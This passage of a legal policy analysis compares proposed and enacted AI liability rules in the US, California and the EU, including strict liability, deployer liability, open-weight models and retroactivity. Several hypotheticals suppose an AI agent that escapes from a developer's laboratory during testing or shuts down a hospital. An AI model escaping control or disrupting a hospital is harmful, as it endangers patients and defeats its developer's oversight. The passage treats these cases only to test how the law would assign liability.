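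The bill covers financial, reputational and emotional harm as well as physical injury, but only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals can sue. A corporation is a "person" under the bill's definitions but probably not an "individual", so a company that runs a hospital might be unable to sue for its own lost income, even though the headings of the main sections refer to harm to a "business". The bill's sponsors could easily fix this gap.

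Product liability law may also fail to cover models that a company is still testing. Strict liability and the usual test for a defective design both depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", so a court could conclude that neither applies to an agent that escapes from a laboratory before its developer has sold it. The Hawley-Murphy bill is better suited to that case.

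Under the bill, deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss them from the case as long as the developer was available and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place and could try to recover the money afterwards. This helps people harmed by a small or foreign developer's system, but it is harsh on a clinic that used a model as intended and whose developer is bankrupt. It also does little for victims of a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would bankrupt the clinic too and the bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

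Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a Republican draft from March 2026, contains similar rules. It would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Blackburn's office writes in its summary that the draft would also let attorneys general and private parties sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The Trump administration considers such new liability and safety rules unnecessary.

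### What states have done

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm by acting autonomously. According to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the law applies to anyone who built, modified or deployed the system. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. In the hospital example, the developer could not defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care or that claimants can't recover lost income in a negligence suit.

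In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and disasters costing at least $500 million. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not give victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue.

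The Future of Life Institute (2026) has since written model bills for other states to adopt. One treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting, when a model causes a catastrophe. The developer would be strictly liable, without victims having to prove a defect. This avoids making developers pay for every small harm from a useful technology, but it makes them strictly liable for the disasters they are least able to pay for. The rule would therefore need an insurance requirement or something similar to have its full effect.

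### Bills that protect developers or override state law

The RISE Act, which the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from liability when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their AI. In return, developers would have to publish documentation about how their systems work. NBC News quotes Lummis as saying that professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice and decisions. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill leaves other uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, to existing law.

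Lummis has a point about mistakes that a professional can spot, such as a model recommending ten times the normal dose of a drug, which a doctor should notice. But a doctor can't correct a hidden flaw. Suppose a model used by 5,000 doctors makes 50 undetectable errors a year, each costing $100,000, and the developer could prevent them all for $2 million. The fix would prevent $5 million in losses a year. If the developer is immune, those losses fall on the doctors or their patients, and each doctor's share averages only $1,000 a year. The doctors would gain by contributing $400 each to the fix, but no single doctor could pay for it. The published documentation might help them choose a safer competitor if it revealed the flaw.

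Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. In exchange, it would create national rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that victims would keep their common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and that states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

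DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that "development" covers everything a developer does before deployment, so the draft act could displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The same definition might also displace a new state liability statute. If a state made developers strictly liable for agents that escape during testing, a developer could argue that the statute specifically regulated development, and the state would reply that it was only compensating victims. Congress could prevent this dispute by exempting all liability laws, not just the common law and laws of general application.

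Critics have focused on the loss of state safety rules. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement reported by ArcaMax that the bill would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum and stop legislators from dealing with new harms. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, since the override would end unless Congress renewed it, but three years is a long time in AI. State attorneys general could also enforce the national rules. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

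Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues developed the FRONTIER Act as part of the same framework. It is still before committees of the US House of Representatives.

### The European Union's rule on defective products

The EU adopted its new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and therefore AI models. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, but frontier developers replace their models so often that most of those in use should soon be covered.

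Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning after release and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls or by its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

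Suppose an AI health app tells a diabetic to take too much insulin, and she is seriously injured. She has a log of the conversation but doesn't know why the model made the mistake. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

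Another presumption could be especially important for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured woman only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the company has to rebut it. The AI LEAD Act would allow, but not require, an American jury to draw a similar inference.

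The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is objective, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. The defence would probably fail if researchers had already published a way to make similar models give dangerous medical advice. It might succeed for a new kind of failure, which makes the directive less strict than Trahan's bill. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

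If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is liable as its manufacturer. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive also removes member states' option to cap total damages for deaths and injuries from identical products. But it does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, so a large enough disaster would still bankrupt them.

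The directive's largest gap is in the losses it covers. It compensates people, not companies, for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, an injured patient could claim compensation, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive would probably not apply to an agent that escaped from a test.

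### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those claims. It applied to cases that depend on proving fault under national law, including claims by companies and victims of discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a developer had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal would not have introduced strict liability.

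The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Opponents thought the proposal duplicated the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, objected that withdrawing it would leave companies with legal uncertainty. The hospital with the lost income now has to rely on its own country's ordinary liability law, which may differ from that of a neighbouring country.

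### Objections to the new liability rules

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have particular reason to worry about liability because they cannot monitor or recall the copies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in a rented data centre and the agent harms another company. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models improve cyber defence and transparency.

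Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Because developers now expect some users to remove safeguards, this clause might give little protection to a developer that releases its model's weights. That seems reasonable for models with highly dangerous abilities, because the developer can choose not to release the weights, and exempting it would reward the riskier choice of releasing them. It is much less reasonable for a small model that adds little to what is already available.

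The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This protects hobbyists and academics while giving the injured person someone to sue. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services.

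Badly drafted rules could also hurt small firms. The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system so broadly that it seems to include almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. A two-person company that sells software for planning hospital shifts would face the same federal liability as OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill avoids this by applying only to frontier developers. Its companion bill on product liability would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its business customers. The AI LEAD Act also restricts such contracts, so it would protect small deployers better than small developers.

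At the September hearing, Republican senators worried more about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said it must not fall behind. Durbin and Hawley answer that liability would encourage companies to build safer products without stopping them from innovating. This is only an assertion, but evidence from other industries suggests that moderate, predictable liability need not reduce research.

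Liability depends on where a product does harm, not on where its developer is based. A Chinese company that sold an AI service to American hospitals would face the same rules as its American competitors. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from deploying AI in the United States unless they appointed an agent there to receive lawsuits. This would work reasonably well for paid services, but it would do little about Chinese model weights that Americans can download for free, or about a military competition in which neither side sells anything.

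The AI LEAD Act would also cover harm that happened before its enactment, provided the lawsuit was filed afterward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers can fairly object that they can't go back and take precautions, and that their insurers never charged for this liability. The bill's supporters can reply that developers already owed a duty of care, and that the families whose losses inspired the bill would otherwise get nothing from it.

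Retroactive liability might deter some harm if companies expected it. Obstetricians seem to have become more careful when they expected courts to strike down a cap on damages. But few developers probably changed a chatbot in 2024 because Congress might pass a particular bill years later. Congress could apply the rules on evidence and unfair contracts to old cases, and reserve strict liability for systems released after the law takes effect. The Constitution already imposes a similar limit on Hawley and Murphy, since it bars Congress from punishing acts that were not crimes when committed.
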